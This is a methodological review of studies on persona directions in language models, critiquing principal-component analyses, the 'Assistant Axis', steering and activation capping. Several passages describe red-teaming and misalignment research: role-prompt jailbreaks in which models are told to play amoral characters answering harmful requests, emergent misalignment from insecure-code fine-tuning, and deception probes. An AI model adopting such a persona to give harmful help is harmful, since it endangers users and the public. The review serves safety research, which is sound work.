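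The participation ratio can also add less information than it seems to. If PC1 has a share $p_1$ of the variance, the ratio can't exceed $1/p_1^2$. For Qwen3-8B, PC1's share is 52.6%, so the limit is 3.6. The reported ratio is 3.4, which adds little to knowing PC1's share. The ratio is more useful for comparing two versions of a model on the same prompts, because the choice of prompts then can't explain a change. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* makes this comparison and reports that fine-tuning on insecure code lowered the ratio, especially in the layers just before the output.

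*The Assistant Axis* reports that the persona-space components together account for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in ordinary chat activations. PC1's own share must be smaller, but Lu's team don't give it. Their wording also leaves open whether "the components" means all 377 to 463 of them or only the first 4 to 19. The result is striking if they mean only the first 4 to 19, but less impressive if they mean all of them, because the same number of random directions would cover about 5% to 10% of the variance even if chat activations varied equally in every direction.

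### Few or similar vectors

After centring, $n$ vectors can yield at most $n-1$ components with any variance. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that the top three components of five personality vectors, one for each of psychology's "Big Five" traits, account for more than 90% of the variance, and treats this as evidence that personality differences are intrinsically low-dimensional. But five vectors yield at most four components, so the top three would account for 75% even if all four were equal.

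Similar vectors have the same effect. Herrmann and colleagues calculated a participation ratio, which they call the effective rank, for their eight vectors. It ranged from 1.85 to 3.74 across the four models. They warn that using the same prompt template to build every vector can alone lower the rank.

A short calculation supports the warning. Suppose each of the eight vectors is the sum of a part of length 1 that all of them share and a part of length 1 that is unique to it, with all these parts at right angles. Without centring, the largest eigenvalue is 9 and the other seven are 1, so

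$$PR=\frac{(9+7)^2}{9^2+7}=\frac{256}{88}\approx 2.9$$

Eight personas with nothing in common except the template would therefore appear to have about three dimensions. Centring would remove the shared part and give the correct number, seven. Any two vectors in this example have a cosine similarity of 0.5. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the reported average absolute similarity is 0.48 and the reported rank is 2.83, almost exactly what a shared template would produce. This doesn't prove that the template is responsible, but it means the low rank isn't evidence of structure among the personas.

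Lu's team had hundreds of vectors and centred them, so their result is more reliable. But Beckmann and Butlin compare Gemma's four components with the more than 4,000 dimensions of its activation space, and 448 centred vectors can span at most 447 dimensions. It would be fairer to compare the four components with the number needed for another set of 448 averaged vectors.

Low dimensionality may not be specific to personas. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports an analysis of activations from six models on prompts that contained worked examples of a task and no personas. Thirty components, out of about 5,000 dimensions, accounted for 40% to 90% of the variance. The analysis pooled individual tokens from every layer, so these numbers aren't directly comparable with those for averaged roles, but they suggest that researchers should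 expect considerable compression even without personas.

### Baselines and resampling

Parallel analysis is one standard test of whether a component is more than an accident of the sample. The researcher shuffles each coordinate's values among the roles, independently of the other coordinates, so that every coordinate keeps its variance but loses its relation to the others. The researcher then keeps only the components that account for more variance than their counterparts in the shuffled data.

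The first few role components almost certainly explain more variance than they would in simple noise. If 463 points were scattered evenly in the 5,120 dimensions of Qwen 3 32B, it would take well over 200 components to reach 70% of the variance, while Lu's team needed only 8. Shuffling is a tougher test if a few coordinates dominate, because they would dominate the shuffled data too. In the example with one outsized coordinate, PC1 would still explain two thirds of the variance after shuffling.

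A split-half test divides the roles at random into two groups, runs the analysis on each and measures the angle between the two versions of PC1. A bootstrap draws 275 roles from the list with replacement and reruns the analysis, repeating both steps perhaps 1,000 times. This gives a range for the direction of PC1, the number of components and the position of the default assistant. The two vectors for a doubled role have to stay together in both tests. If they landed in different halves, the halves would agree partly because they contained near-copies of the same characters.

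These tests would take little computing, since they reuse the stored activations. Lu's team report none of them for the role components. Other studies ran related checks, mostly on something else:

- Qin and colleagues, besides shuffling the level labels, held out some of the roles. The rank correlation between level and position was still 0.934 in both 8B models, although the level averages in Qwen were no longer perfectly in order. This tests the labelled contrast vector and not the components.
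- Geng and colleagues compared the relations among traits in the model with those in millions of human ratings of fictional characters. The two sets of relations correlated at 0.765, far outside the range for shuffled traits. The team also split the human raters into halves 100 times, with nearly perfect agreement, but did not split the traits.
- Xu and colleagues used a bootstrap to compare ways of measuring distance between personas.
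- Malik and ElSherief compared the order of their six personas across layers. The average rank correlation was 0.85 for PC1 and 0.70 for PC2 and PC3. With six points, a single correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and neighbouring layers are far from independent.

*Persona-Model Collapse* comes closest to resampling the characters, since it uses random subsets of 80% of the personas. None of these checks establishes how stable the leading role component is. Even if a bootstrap showed that the component was stable, it would still depend on the role list.

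In the reasoning study, Herrmann and colleagues tried to use a model's positions along the eight persona vectors as it reasoned to predict whether it would answer a multiple-choice question correctly. The predictions were reasonably good, but a baseline of eight random directions did about as well. Without that baseline, readers could easily have attributed the result to the personas.

### Components that come from smoothness

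Principal component analysis produces gradients and waves when similarity between points declines gradually with distance. Geneticists had interpreted these patterns on maps of principal components as traces of ancient migrations. Novembre and Stephens, in *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation* (2008), showed that the same patterns appear whenever nearby populations are genetically more alike than distant ones, even without any particular migration.

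The same thing could happen with characters. Imagine a long row of roles from the most sober to the most fanciful, in which each role differs from the one before by a random step in activation space. The only structure is the order of the row. Component $k$ then has approximately the share

$$\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

of the variance, which is 61% for PC1, 15% for PC2 and 7% for PC3. PC1 follows the row from one end to the other. PC2 separates both ends from the middle, and PC3 goes up and down once more. Two components cover more than 70% of the variance, and a researcher could easily take PC2 for a second attribute of the characters.

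There is decent evidence that this isn't the main explanation for the Lu study's results. In such a row, a character at the far end of PC1 would also be at an extreme of PC2. The default assistant is at the edge of PC1 but well inside the range on each component from PC2 to PC10.

The Granularity data are more open to the objection because Qin and colleagues chose roles along an ordered scale. In the random walk, PC1 has four times the variance of PC2. The ratio of PC1 to the largest remaining component is 4.1 in Qwen3-8B and 3.5 in Llama 3.1 8B. The similarity could well be a coincidence. A plot of the remaining component would help. If individuals and nations lie together at one end and organisations at the other, that component is probably a by-product of the scale.

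### Straight lines through a curved space

Points on a circle need only one number each, the angle, but principal component analysis finds two components of equal variance. In general, it describes a curved surface with more components than the surface has dimensions. This may partly explain why Xu and colleagues needed hundreds of components for personas with an intrinsic dimension of about 20, although noise would also add components.

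Curvature also affects distances, because the straight line between two personas may pass through a region where the model has no personas. Xu's team therefore linked each persona to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route through these links. They also rescaled distances locally, so that a step in a direction where personas rarely vary counted as longer.

To test the result, the researchers gave the personas 150 questions about behaviour, such as how to handle a moral conflict or a risk. They then formed 10,000 triplets, each with one persona, a second that behaved similarly and a third that behaved very differently. A distance measure succeeds on a triplet if it places the second persona closer to the first than the third, so random guessing would succeed half the time.

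| Distance measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 62.1% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Straight line, rescaled | 64.3% | 63.9% | 63.0% |
| Route through neighbours | 65.8% | 65.1% | 64.3% |
| Route through neighbours, rescaled | 68.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |

In Llama, the full method gained 6.1 percentage points over the straight line. Rescaling alone, in a flat space, gained 2.2 of those points. This matters for the component analyses, which did not rescale, because it suggests that a direction's importance for behaviour is not proportional to its variance.

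Following the route through neighbours gained 3.7 points by itself. Xu's team attribute this to curvature, but such a route also gets longer when it has to go around a sparsely populated region, even in a flat space. They found that their curvature estimates differed between types of persona even at equal density. This gives their explanation some support, but it doesn't show how much of the gain in the table comes from curvature.

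The improvement is modest. Even the best measure failed on almost a third of the triplets, although the third persona's behaviour was at least three times as distant as the second's. The gain was 11 to 12 points for the quarter of pairs where the route deviated most from a straight line, but only 1 to 1.5 points for the quarter where it deviated least.

Xu's team found that professionals form dense clusters while fictional characters are more isolated. If the same holds for the 275 roles, a given distance along PC1 may mean something different near roles like consultant than near roles like ghost. PC1 could still put the roles in a sensible order, but its distances would be less reliable.

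### From few dimensions to few minds

Beckmann and Butlin use the low dimensionality of persona space in a philosophical argument about what counts as one mind in a language model. A single model holds many conversations at once and can change character within any of them. They consider three candidates for the mind: the model's activity in one conversation, a stretch of a conversation with one persona, and the mechanisms behind a persona wherever it appears. The last two require personas to be more than an unlimited number of temporary roles.

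The argument uses low dimension twice. First, low dimension is presented as a sign that what looks like an unlimited catalogue of characters is "surface variation on a handful of dimensions". The second use builds on the view that we should attribute minds in whatever way best predicts behaviour. According to the argument, a theory of personas would predict behaviour better than one that assumes a single set of goals, and it would stay manageable because persona space has few dimensions and few stable regions.

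Even if the count rose to twenty dimensions, that would still be far fewer than several thousand, so characters would still share a good deal of structure. But "a handful" depends on setting the threshold at 70% of the variance, and the remaining 30% could include differences that matter a great deal for a mind. For example, the angel and the demon lie at about the same distance from the assistant, and the difference between their values may account for little of the variance.

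The second step is more sensitive to the number of dimensions. If each dimension had only three distinguishable levels, four dimensions would allow 81 profiles and 20 would allow about 3.5 billion. A theory with 81 kinds of character is manageable. One with billions could be too if behaviour depended on each dimension in a simple way, but the variance figures provide no evidence about whether it does.

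A persona space with few dimensions could still contain many minds, since even a line has infinitely many points. Beckmann and Butlin acknowledge that low dimensionality doesn't provide discrete targets, and that the evidence for it comes from one study of fairly small models. To support the view that a persona is the same mind across conversations, they rely on a separate hypothesis, that persona space contains stable regions with natural boundaries.

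The argument depends mostly on that hypothesis, but principal component analysis can't test it, because a smooth cloud and a set of separate clusters can have the same covariance matrix. The dense clusters of professionals in *PersonaManifold* don't establish it either, since a collection with many similar professions will produce dense clusters whether or not the model tends to settle into them. To find a stable region, researchers would have to push a model slightly away from a persona during a conversation and see whether it returns.

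## Giving a component a name and testing the name by steering

Lu's team named each component by looking at which roles lie at its two ends and describing the contrast. On PC1, bard, ghost and leviathan lie towards one end and evaluator, reviewer and consultant towards the other. "Closeness to the assistant" describes this contrast well, but so do several other names. Steering gives some evidence for choosing among them, though less than its striking examples suggest.

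The team describe their readings of PC2 and PC3 as mainly qualitative, made with help from a language model, and say that a rigorous account would need steering experiments and quantitative tests. When they mapped traits instead of roles, they gave a similar first component a different kind of name, calling it regulated versus reactive in Gemma and Qwen, and agreeable versus antagonistic in Llama. They add that one end has the traits they would expect of the assistant. But if they had only mapped traits, PC1 might well have been described in the literature as a dimension of personality.

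### Four names for PC1

Besides closeness to the assistant, PC1 could measure professional versus literary register, realistic versus fantastical characters, or analytical versus expressive ones. An evaluator would be at one end and a ghost at the other under all four names, so only characters with mixed attributes can show which name fits best. The table shows where five such characters should fall on PC1 under each name. The bohemian comes from the published list, and the other four would need new prompts.

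| Character | Closeness to the assistant | Professional or literary | Realistic or fantastical | Analytical or expressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bohemian | Bard end | Bard end | Evaluator end | Bard end |
| Ghost who writes audit reports | Unclear | Evaluator end | Bard end | Evaluator end |
| Fraudster who writes careful business letters | Bard end | Evaluator end | Evaluator end | Evaluator end |
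| Nurse who comforts patients in plain words | Evaluator end | Middle | Evaluator end | Bard end |
| AI assistant that answers in verse | Evaluator end | Bard end | Evaluator end | Bard end |

The bohemian is among the most extreme roles at the bard end in both Gemma and Qwen, as are the hermit in Gemma and the wanderer in Qwen. None of these roles is more fantastical than an accountant, so "realistic versus fantastical" can't fully explain the component. They don't rule out the other three names.

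The "unclear" entry points to a weakness of the first name. "Assistant" can mean an identity (an AI that some company developed), a job (answering requests) or a way of writing. The ghost who writes audit reports matches the assistant in some of these respects but not others. Moral character seems to matter little, since the angel and the demon are about equally far from the assistant. The fraudster might therefore be closer to the evaluator than the first name predicts.

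The first name also refers to a particular character, which developers could change. Suppose a company trained a model whose default persona is a flamboyant storyteller. The roles should keep their order and the default should move to the bard end if PC1 measures register, whereas the roles should reorder around the new default if PC1 measures closeness to the default. Base Gemma, which has no default assistant, had a similar PC1 when it processed the same text, which fits a descriptive name better. The lay summary of *The Assistant Axis* on the ICML page is also closer to a description, since it associates the direction with "helpful, professional human archetypes".

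The default assistant's position at the edge of PC1 supports the first name less than it seems to, because a sober, analytical writer would be at that end under any of the four names. Something similar happened when Mahadik and Skapars mapped deceptive and honest characters, such as a spin doctor and a whistleblower. The default assistant lay near the honest group at one end of PC1, and they named that axis after deception.

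Other languages offer a more direct test. The default assistant is still the default assistant in Swahili, so if the first name is right, it should lie at the assistant end. Yoo and colleagues projected Qwen3-32B's default state in 31 languages onto the English Assistant Axis, the contrast vector. In all 30 other languages it lay further from the assistant end than in English, and the gap tended to be larger for languages with a smaller share of web text (a rank correlation of 0.831). The model may be less of an assistant in those languages, or the axis may partly measure something else, such as the language of the text. The projections alone can't separate the two explanations.

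### Words and features along the axis

Researchers can also look at which words a direction makes the model more likely to write. Yoo's team did this with the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in a later layer changes when a number in an earlier layer changes slightly. The method averages this table over many prompts and combines it with the matrix that turns the final activation into scores for each token. This gives one direction in the earlier layer for every token in the vocabulary. The team then looked for the few token directions that best reconstruct the Assistant Axis.

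The first token the procedure picked was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 of the 31 languages, and "activities", "actions" or "subsidies" in four more. The tokens at the opposite end were mostly Chinese literary terms. These tokens fit a contrast between the assistant and role-play, but they fit a contrast between professional and literary register at least as well.

The extraction questions may also have contributed. One asks how to evaluate a policy change and another how to reform global economic systems, so an ordinary answer would contain many recommendations and policies. The word "subsidies" seems more likely to come from these topics than from an assistant's character.

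*Many Are My Names* gives another reason to expect that a single axis mixes several attributes. To label the features that distinguished the assistant, role-play and stories, Danilov's team amplified and suppressed each one, and a judge model compared 72 steered texts per feature with 36 unsteered ones. The team kept a feature only if at least 10 of 12 texts showed the same effect in at least two of six test conditions, and then labelled it by hand.

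At the middle layer of Gemma 3 4B, 225 features passed. Of these, 48 changed the tone of the text (more formal, childlike or gritty, for example), 35 made it more vivid and literary, and 24 introduced a subject such as machinery or animals. Only five brought out the assistant. These counts don't measure shares of variance, and some of the features mainly distinguish stories. Still, the difference between assistant and role-play activations probably includes a lot of tone and literary style, along with a smaller part specific to the assistant.

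### Persona directions compared with style and topic

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (July 2026) directly tested whether persona directions are really style directions, using a single model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model wrote a response under a neutral system prompt, then processed that response under two other system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Because the response was identical both times, the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker.

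Nadaf collected these differences in four domains, including code and sports, and did the same for contrasts in style and in topic. Each type of contrast used 12 pairs of descriptions, so that none had an advantage in variety. For each type, Nadaf then extracted an eight-dimensional subspace that the four domains had in common. The overlap between two such subspaces is

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\cos^2\theta_i$$

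where $r$ is 8 and the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the two subspaces, after pairing their directions as closely as possible. Identical subspaces have an overlap of 1 and perpendicular ones have an overlap of 0. For two random subspaces of this size, the expected value is 8/5,120, or about 0.0016.

The persona subspace overlapped the style subspace by 0.182 and the topic subspace by 0.097. Nadaf had set a limit of 0.30 in advance, and concludes that persona is distinct from style but has a stylistic component. That seems right for the contrast in the study. But the random baseline is very low, and the overlap with topic is probably a better guide to how much two different contrasts overlap simply because both come from system prompts. By that standard, persona overlaps with style nearly twice as much as one might expect.

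The result is only loosely relevant to PC1. The differences between a reckless adviser and a cautious one are not the same as those between a ghost and an evaluator, and a style contrast such as formal versus casual may miss theatrical prose. An average over eight dimensions can also obscure a strong overlap in one of them. If one persona direction lay entirely inside the style subspace and the other seven each overlapped with that subspace by 0.065, the average would still be 0.182. PC1 is a single direction and could be the one that overlaps strongly with style.

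The same method would work for PC1. Researchers could put identical answers after two prompts for an ordinary assistant, one asking for business prose and the other for literary prose, and measure the cosine similarity between the resulting style direction and PC1.

### PC1 and the contrast vector

Researchers can get a contrast vector from any list of roles, even one containing only accountants, by subtracting the roles' average activation from the default assistant's. The finding about persona space is therefore that the Assistant Axis, defined this way, lies fairly close to PC1, not that it exists. Its cosine similarity with PC1 is above 0.71 at the middle layer and above 0.60 at every layer.

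Random directions are too weak a baseline for judging the cosine similarity of 0.71. In $d$ dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, which is 0.014 for the 5,120 dimensions of Qwen 3 32B. But the two vectors compared here come from one model's answers to the same questions, so they probably lie largely within the few directions along which those answers vary.

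In a space of $k$ equally important dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{k}$ in absolute value with PC1. Qin and colleagues found participation ratios between 3.4 and 8.6 for their roles. With five dimensions, the typical absolute value is 0.45, and it exceeds 0.71 about 11% of the time. The baseline is higher if PC1 has more variance than the other components. For example, if PC1 accounted for 30% of the variance, a typical role vector would have a cosine similarity of roughly 0.55 with it.

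All three models exceeded 0.71. If the tests were independent, this would happen by chance about once in 700 times. They share the same roles, prompts and questions, so they are not independent, but chance alone is still an unlikely explanation.

The alignment is also only partial. At a cosine similarity of 0.71, the Assistant Axis and PC1 are about 45 degrees apart, and only about half of the axis's squared length (0.71² ≈ 0.50) lies along PC1. The other half could include the effect of the role instruction itself, which centring mostly removes from PC1.

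Many other characters would pass the same test. Researchers could subtract the mean of all roles from the evaluator's vector and call the result the Evaluator Axis. It would align closely with PC1 because the evaluator lies near one end. The default assistant lies 0.03 inside the edge of the range on PC1, so at least one role must lie further out. The alignment between PC1 and the Assistant Axis therefore largely reflects the default assistant's extreme position on PC1 and adds little independent support for the name.

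The contrast vector seems fairly stable when the comparison group changes. Yoo's team built another version with only five roles on the far side, and it had a cosine similarity of 0.831 with the published axis. Some agreement was to be expected, because they picked the five roles from the far end of that axis. A contrast vector with a stable direction and useful effects is enough to support the narrower claim in the ICML abstract of *The Assistant Axis*.

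### Steering instruct models

Lu's team tested those effects with the 50 roles closest on average to the assistant. They wrote new system prompts for these roles and asked the model who it was, what its name was, where it came from, whether it was a large language model and whether it was role-playing. A judge model then sorted the answers, mainly by whether the speaker was an AI assistant, a human, some other nonhuman character or a mystical voice.

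Steering away from the assistant made all three models take on other identities more often. Qwen tended to invent a human past, Gemma tended to take on nonhuman characters, and Llama took on human and nonhuman identities equally often. Under the strongest steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, poetic prose.

Some of these answers fit some of the proposed names better than others. When Qwen played an economist, steering replaced its usual statement that it was a language model with a claim that it was born in São Paulo. A Brazilian economist is still a realistic, professional and presumably analytical character, so closeness to the assistant explains this change better than the other names do. Gemma's answers fit the literary name better. Without steering, it played a judge as an AI called Judge LawBot. With steering, it was still a judge, but it announced "I am the gavel" and continued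 in that style. The direction may combine identity and style, in proportions that differ between models.

The contrast vector partly builds in this change of identity, because the filter for fully played roles favoured responses that don't mention being an AI. Steering with PC1 had similar effects, except that Qwen invented human experiences more often and used the mystical voice less often.

The team also tested whether steering reduces harmful answers, using 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a system prompt that assigns a character likely to answer it. Without steering, the models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when given the questions alone. Steering towards the assistant reduced the rate substantially. The models usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer.

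Constant steering can damage ordinary answers, so Lu's team developed a gentler version called activation capping. It changes an activation only if its position along the axis falls below a threshold $\tau$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0)$$

Here $h$ is the activation and $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1. If the threshold is 10 and the activation's projection onto the axis is 4, the formula adds 6 units along the axis. If the projection is 12, the formula leaves the activation unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, the best settings reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks of general ability.

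Capping along PC1 reduced harmful answers less than capping along the contrast vector in both models. This suggests that some of what keeps the assistant harmless lies in the part of the contrast vector outside PC1. The team ran the PC1 tests with different software, which lowered benchmark scores by 2% to 3%, so the two methods' effects on ability aren't directly comparable.

These experiments are good evidence that the Assistant Axis affects behaviour. They can't show that it ranks first, because the ranking depends on how much the roles vary along a direction, whereas steering measures how behaviour changes when researchers push the model along it. Lu's team leave steering tests of the later components to future work, so it is unclear whether steering along PC2 would have a smaller effect.

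Steering along the Granularity Axis also changes a model's answers. When Qin's team added the axis to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on 12 prompts that allowed a local answer, a judge's rating of the answers' social scale rose from 2.00 to 3.17 out of 5. In Qwen3-8B, the rating rose from 2.17 to 2.67. Steering Llama in the other direction on general policy questions lowered the rating from 4.53 to 3.13, but 42.5% of the answers degenerated. Neither the Assistant Axis nor random directions reproduced the shifts in scale. So each axis can have a specific effect in a model, regardless of which one is the first principal component for a given role list.

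A strong effect can also have more than one interpretation. Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the activations throughout a fine-tuning run that normally makes the model broadly misaligned. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach, so the subspace could represent a reckless persona or something more general that this kind of training relies on.

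### Different directions with the same effect

A February 2026 result raises a more basic problem. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's behaviour can't determine a unique steering direction. For a small push of strength $\alpha$ along $v$, the model's output scores change approximately in a straight line:

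$$o(h+\alpha v)\approx o(h)+\alpha Jv$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian from the steered layer to the output. The null space of $J$ is the set of directions $v_0$ for which $Jv_0=0$, so pushing along them has no effect on the output. For any such direction, $J(v+v_0)=Jv$. Steering with $v+v_0$ therefore has the same effect as steering with $v$, even though the two can point in quite different directions.

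In two dimensions, let the output depend only on the first coordinate, so that $J=(1\;\;0)$. Adding either (1, 0) or (1, 3) then raises the output by 1, although the two vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.32. An experimenter who saw only the output could not tell which vector the model "really" uses.

Applying the proof to language models takes some care. The Jacobian changes from prompt to prompt, so two vectors are equivalent in general only if their difference lies in the null space for every prompt. An exact null space may not exist, since the output has many more entries than the activation. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that the effective rank of $J$ is often lower than the number of dimensions, so in practice many directions have very little effect. The proof also relies on the straight-line approximation, which becomes less accurate with stronger steering.

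They tested the idea in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B with five traits, such as formality and politeness. For each trait, they built a contrast vector from 50 pairs of prompts, added a random perpendicular vector of length 1, and checked whether the steered texts scored differently on the trait. They measured the difference with Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average $d$ values ranged from 0.059 to 0.186. In a larger test with 50 random vectors, $d$ exceeded 0.2 for sentiment in both models (0.291 and 0.265) and for politeness in Llama (0.243).

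This test is less demanding when the original vector is longer. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns an original vector of length 1 by 45 degrees, but it turns one of length 10 by less than 6 degrees, so a similar effect would not be surprising in that case.

Another of their experiments, closer to the question about PC1, compared each contrast vector with the first principal component of the activations from the same prompts. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the largest difference in effect was a Cohen's $d$ of about 0.25. The scores could also be similar because neither vector had much effect. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions and $d$ was only 0.19, which would be easy to explain if both had barely changed the text's sentiment.

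Yoo's team provide a clearer example, because their steering had large effects. They used a jailbreak that tells Qwen3-32B to play an amoral character, followed by 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages. The model gave clear harmful help 51.1% of the time without steering, 22.9% with strong steering towards the assistant and 57.7% with steering away from it. When the team steered away from the assistant, harmful help was on average only 2.1 percentage points more common with each language's own axis than with the English one. The nine languages include Swahili and Chinese, whose axes have cosine similarities of just 0.378 and 0.62 with the English axis.

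The similar effects could arise without a null space, because two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.6 share a substantial component, which may produce most of the effect. This could also explain why PC1 and the contrast vector had similar effects in most of the Lu team's steering tests. With or without a null space, successful steering doesn't identify a unique direction.

Researchers can still validly compute the contrast vector, PC1 and the cosine similarity between them from the stored activations. But they can't infer that the model represents the assistant along a direction just because steering along it makes the model more assistant-like. A developer who only wants fewer harmful answers can mostly ignore this problem, but it matters much more for claims about how a model organises its characters.

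### Probes built on persona components

Persona components can also help detect behaviour. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations, for example to recognise deception. Probes that do well on data like their training data often do poorly on other data, because they pick up incidental features such as topic or prompt format. Mahadik and Skapars tested whether persona components would help.

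Researchers built one map from 16 characters (eight deceptive, seven honest and the default assistant) and another from 11 characters for sycophancy. For each response in ten datasets, they reduced the activation of Llama 3.2 3B to its positions on the first three components and trained probes on those three numbers. For most pairs of datasets, a probe trained on one and tested on the other did better with the three numbers than with the full activation. When the training and test data came from the same dataset, some probes did worse with the three numbers. The results in an 8B model were broadly similar.

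This favours persona components, because components that captured only the wording of the role prompts would be of little use on datasets unrelated to those prompts. But some of the gain may come from having fewer inputs. The training sets had between 84 and 599 examples, and a classifier with thousands of inputs can easily overfit so little data. For a map that combined deception and sycophancy, Mahadik and Skapars also tried random subspaces and components of the evaluation data itself. Any claim that the persona directions themselves help depends on how much they outperform these controls.

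A probe can also work even if no one knows what its inputs represent. The classifier would give the same scores whether the first component of the deception map represented dishonesty, distance from the assistant or a mixture of the two. The sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters, and probes on raw activations transferred well within each cluster but poorly between them. Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether such clusters reflect distinct persona states in the model or come from how they built the axis.

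## What agreement between models shows

*The Assistant Axis* finds nearly the same PC1 in three models from three companies, which is perhaps its most persuasive result. This agreement rules out a quirk of one model. But all three models were studied with the same design, so the agreement could come from a general property of language models or from the role list.

### Comparing the order of the roles

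Lu's team took each role's loading on PC1 in one model, took the same role's loading in a second model, and correlated the two lists. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the loadings of role $i$ in the two models, the correlation is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

Here is a made-up example with five roles:

| Role | Loading in model A | Loading in model B |
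|---|---|---|
| Consultant | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Tutor | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Soldier | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Hermit | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Ghost | −0.5 | −0.4 |

Both columns have a mean of zero, so the correlation is 0.86/√(0.86 × 0.94), or 0.96, even though the hermit and the ghost have swapped places.

This calculation doesn't use the coordinates of the activation space, so it works for models with separate spaces. For the same reason, it can't show that two models use the same direction. Rotating Llama's entire activation space would change every direction in it but leave every loading the same. The figure of 0.92 therefore means that the roles have a similar order and spacing across the models.

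A correlation of 0.92 still leaves room for differences. If the loadings roughly followed a bell curve, two models with that correlation should share about three of their five most extreme roles at each end. Qwen and Llama do share three at the assistant-like end (evaluator, reviewer and consultant), but they share none at the other end, where Qwen has bohemian, wanderer, trickster, exile and actor, and Llama has ghost, hermit, wraith, leviathan and bard. Most of Qwen's are human misfits and most of Llama's are spirits or monsters, so calling this "the same axis" is a slight simplification.

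Two axes can also rank the roles similarly while measuring different attributes. Suppose PC1 measured professional register in one model and closeness to the assistant in another. The loadings would still correlate strongly if the roles with a professional register were also the ones closest to the assistant. A correlation of 0.92 would require the two attributes to correlate very closely across the list of roles, which rules out many pairs of attributes but probably not this one.

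### Why three models are not three confirmations

The three models shared the same roles, prompts, questions, judge and analysis by design. All the prompts were in English, and Yoo and colleagues found that the Assistant Axis changes with the language even within Qwen3-32B. Each model wrote its own answers, so the results could still differ somewhat between models.

The models may also be similar because they were trained on similar data. Their large collections of web text probably overlap heavily, and many developers also train on chat responses written by other models. There is little direct evidence of how far this applies to Gemma, Qwen and Llama, since none of their developers has published its full training data.

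Some indirect evidence comes from a study of emotions. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, gave twelve models the same short passages about 21 emotions, such as afraid, proud and gloomy. The models came from six families, with a base and an instruct version of each. For every model, Jeong measured how far apart each of the 210 pairs of emotions lay, and then compared the models by rank correlation. Five of the families agreed at 0.74 to 0.92. (The sixth, Gemma 3 1B, agreed poorly with the rest, probably because its activations all pointed in nearly the same direction.)

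Within each of the five families, the base and instruct versions agreed at 0.92 or more. Most of the shared structure for emotions therefore seems to exist before post-training, so chat data copied from other models is unlikely to be its main source. Similar pre-training text and the use of the same passages for every model are more likely sources. This may not hold for personas, because post-training directly targets the model's character.

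Jeong also extracted the emotions from two of the models by a second method, having them write emotional stories. The results of the two methods correlated at only 0.09 in Mistral 7B and 0.36 in Llama 3.1 8B. The methods differed in several ways, including the layer and the token at which Jeong took the activation, so it's hard to say which difference mattered. But different models under one method agreed far better than one model did under two methods. If the same is true of personas, a high correlation between models mostly reflects the researchers' use of the same method on each.

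The closest parallel to the 0.92 correlation comes from a study without role-play. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had two language models write roughly two million short stories in matched pairs. The stories in a pair have the same setting and characters, but one shows a concept such as honesty and the other shows its opposite. The team ran the stories through Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, from the same three families as the models in the Lu study, and built a contrast vector for each of 1,036 concepts. They then correlated the concepts' loadings between models, much as Lu's team had done with roles.

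Each of Qwen's first six components matched the component with the same number in the other two models, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.99. The first component separates good from bad, such as earning trust from breaking it. Giving three models from these families the same text can therefore be enough to produce correlations of 0.93 or more on a leading component, so a correlation of 0.92 is roughly what one should expect.

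Scherbakov and colleagues conclude that, for broad questions about how concepts relate, any one of their three models can stand in for the others. If that is right, testing all three adds little to testing one. They also compared the 20 words that each concept vector most strongly promotes in each model, and found that two models typically shared only about one word for the same concept. The relations between concepts can therefore be very similar across models even when the vectors for the same concept promote quite different words.

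Statisticians have a formula for how much correlated measurements are worth. If the errors of $n$ measurements correlate at $\rho$, they carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With three models and a correlation of 0.8, this gives 3/2.6, or about 1.2. Nobody knows the right value of $\rho$ here, and it depends on the claim. For the claim that models order these 275 roles in a certain way, the three models are fairly good replications. For the claim that closeness to the assistant is the main axis whatever the roles, all three results rest on one list, so there has been one test.

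Using 75 social roles, Qin and colleagues found that the first principal component was social scale in four models from two families. One of these models was Qwen3-32B, where the first component with Lu's roles had been closeness to the assistant. Agreement between models therefore doesn't prove that an axis is the main one in persona space, because if it did, Qwen3-32B would have two different main axes.

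### The components that agree less

One argument for the axis is that models often disagree on PC2 and PC3 for roles. If a shared design forced models to agree, they should agree on those components too. But the trait analysis in the same study and the concept stories show a different pattern.

| Vectors | Models compared | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
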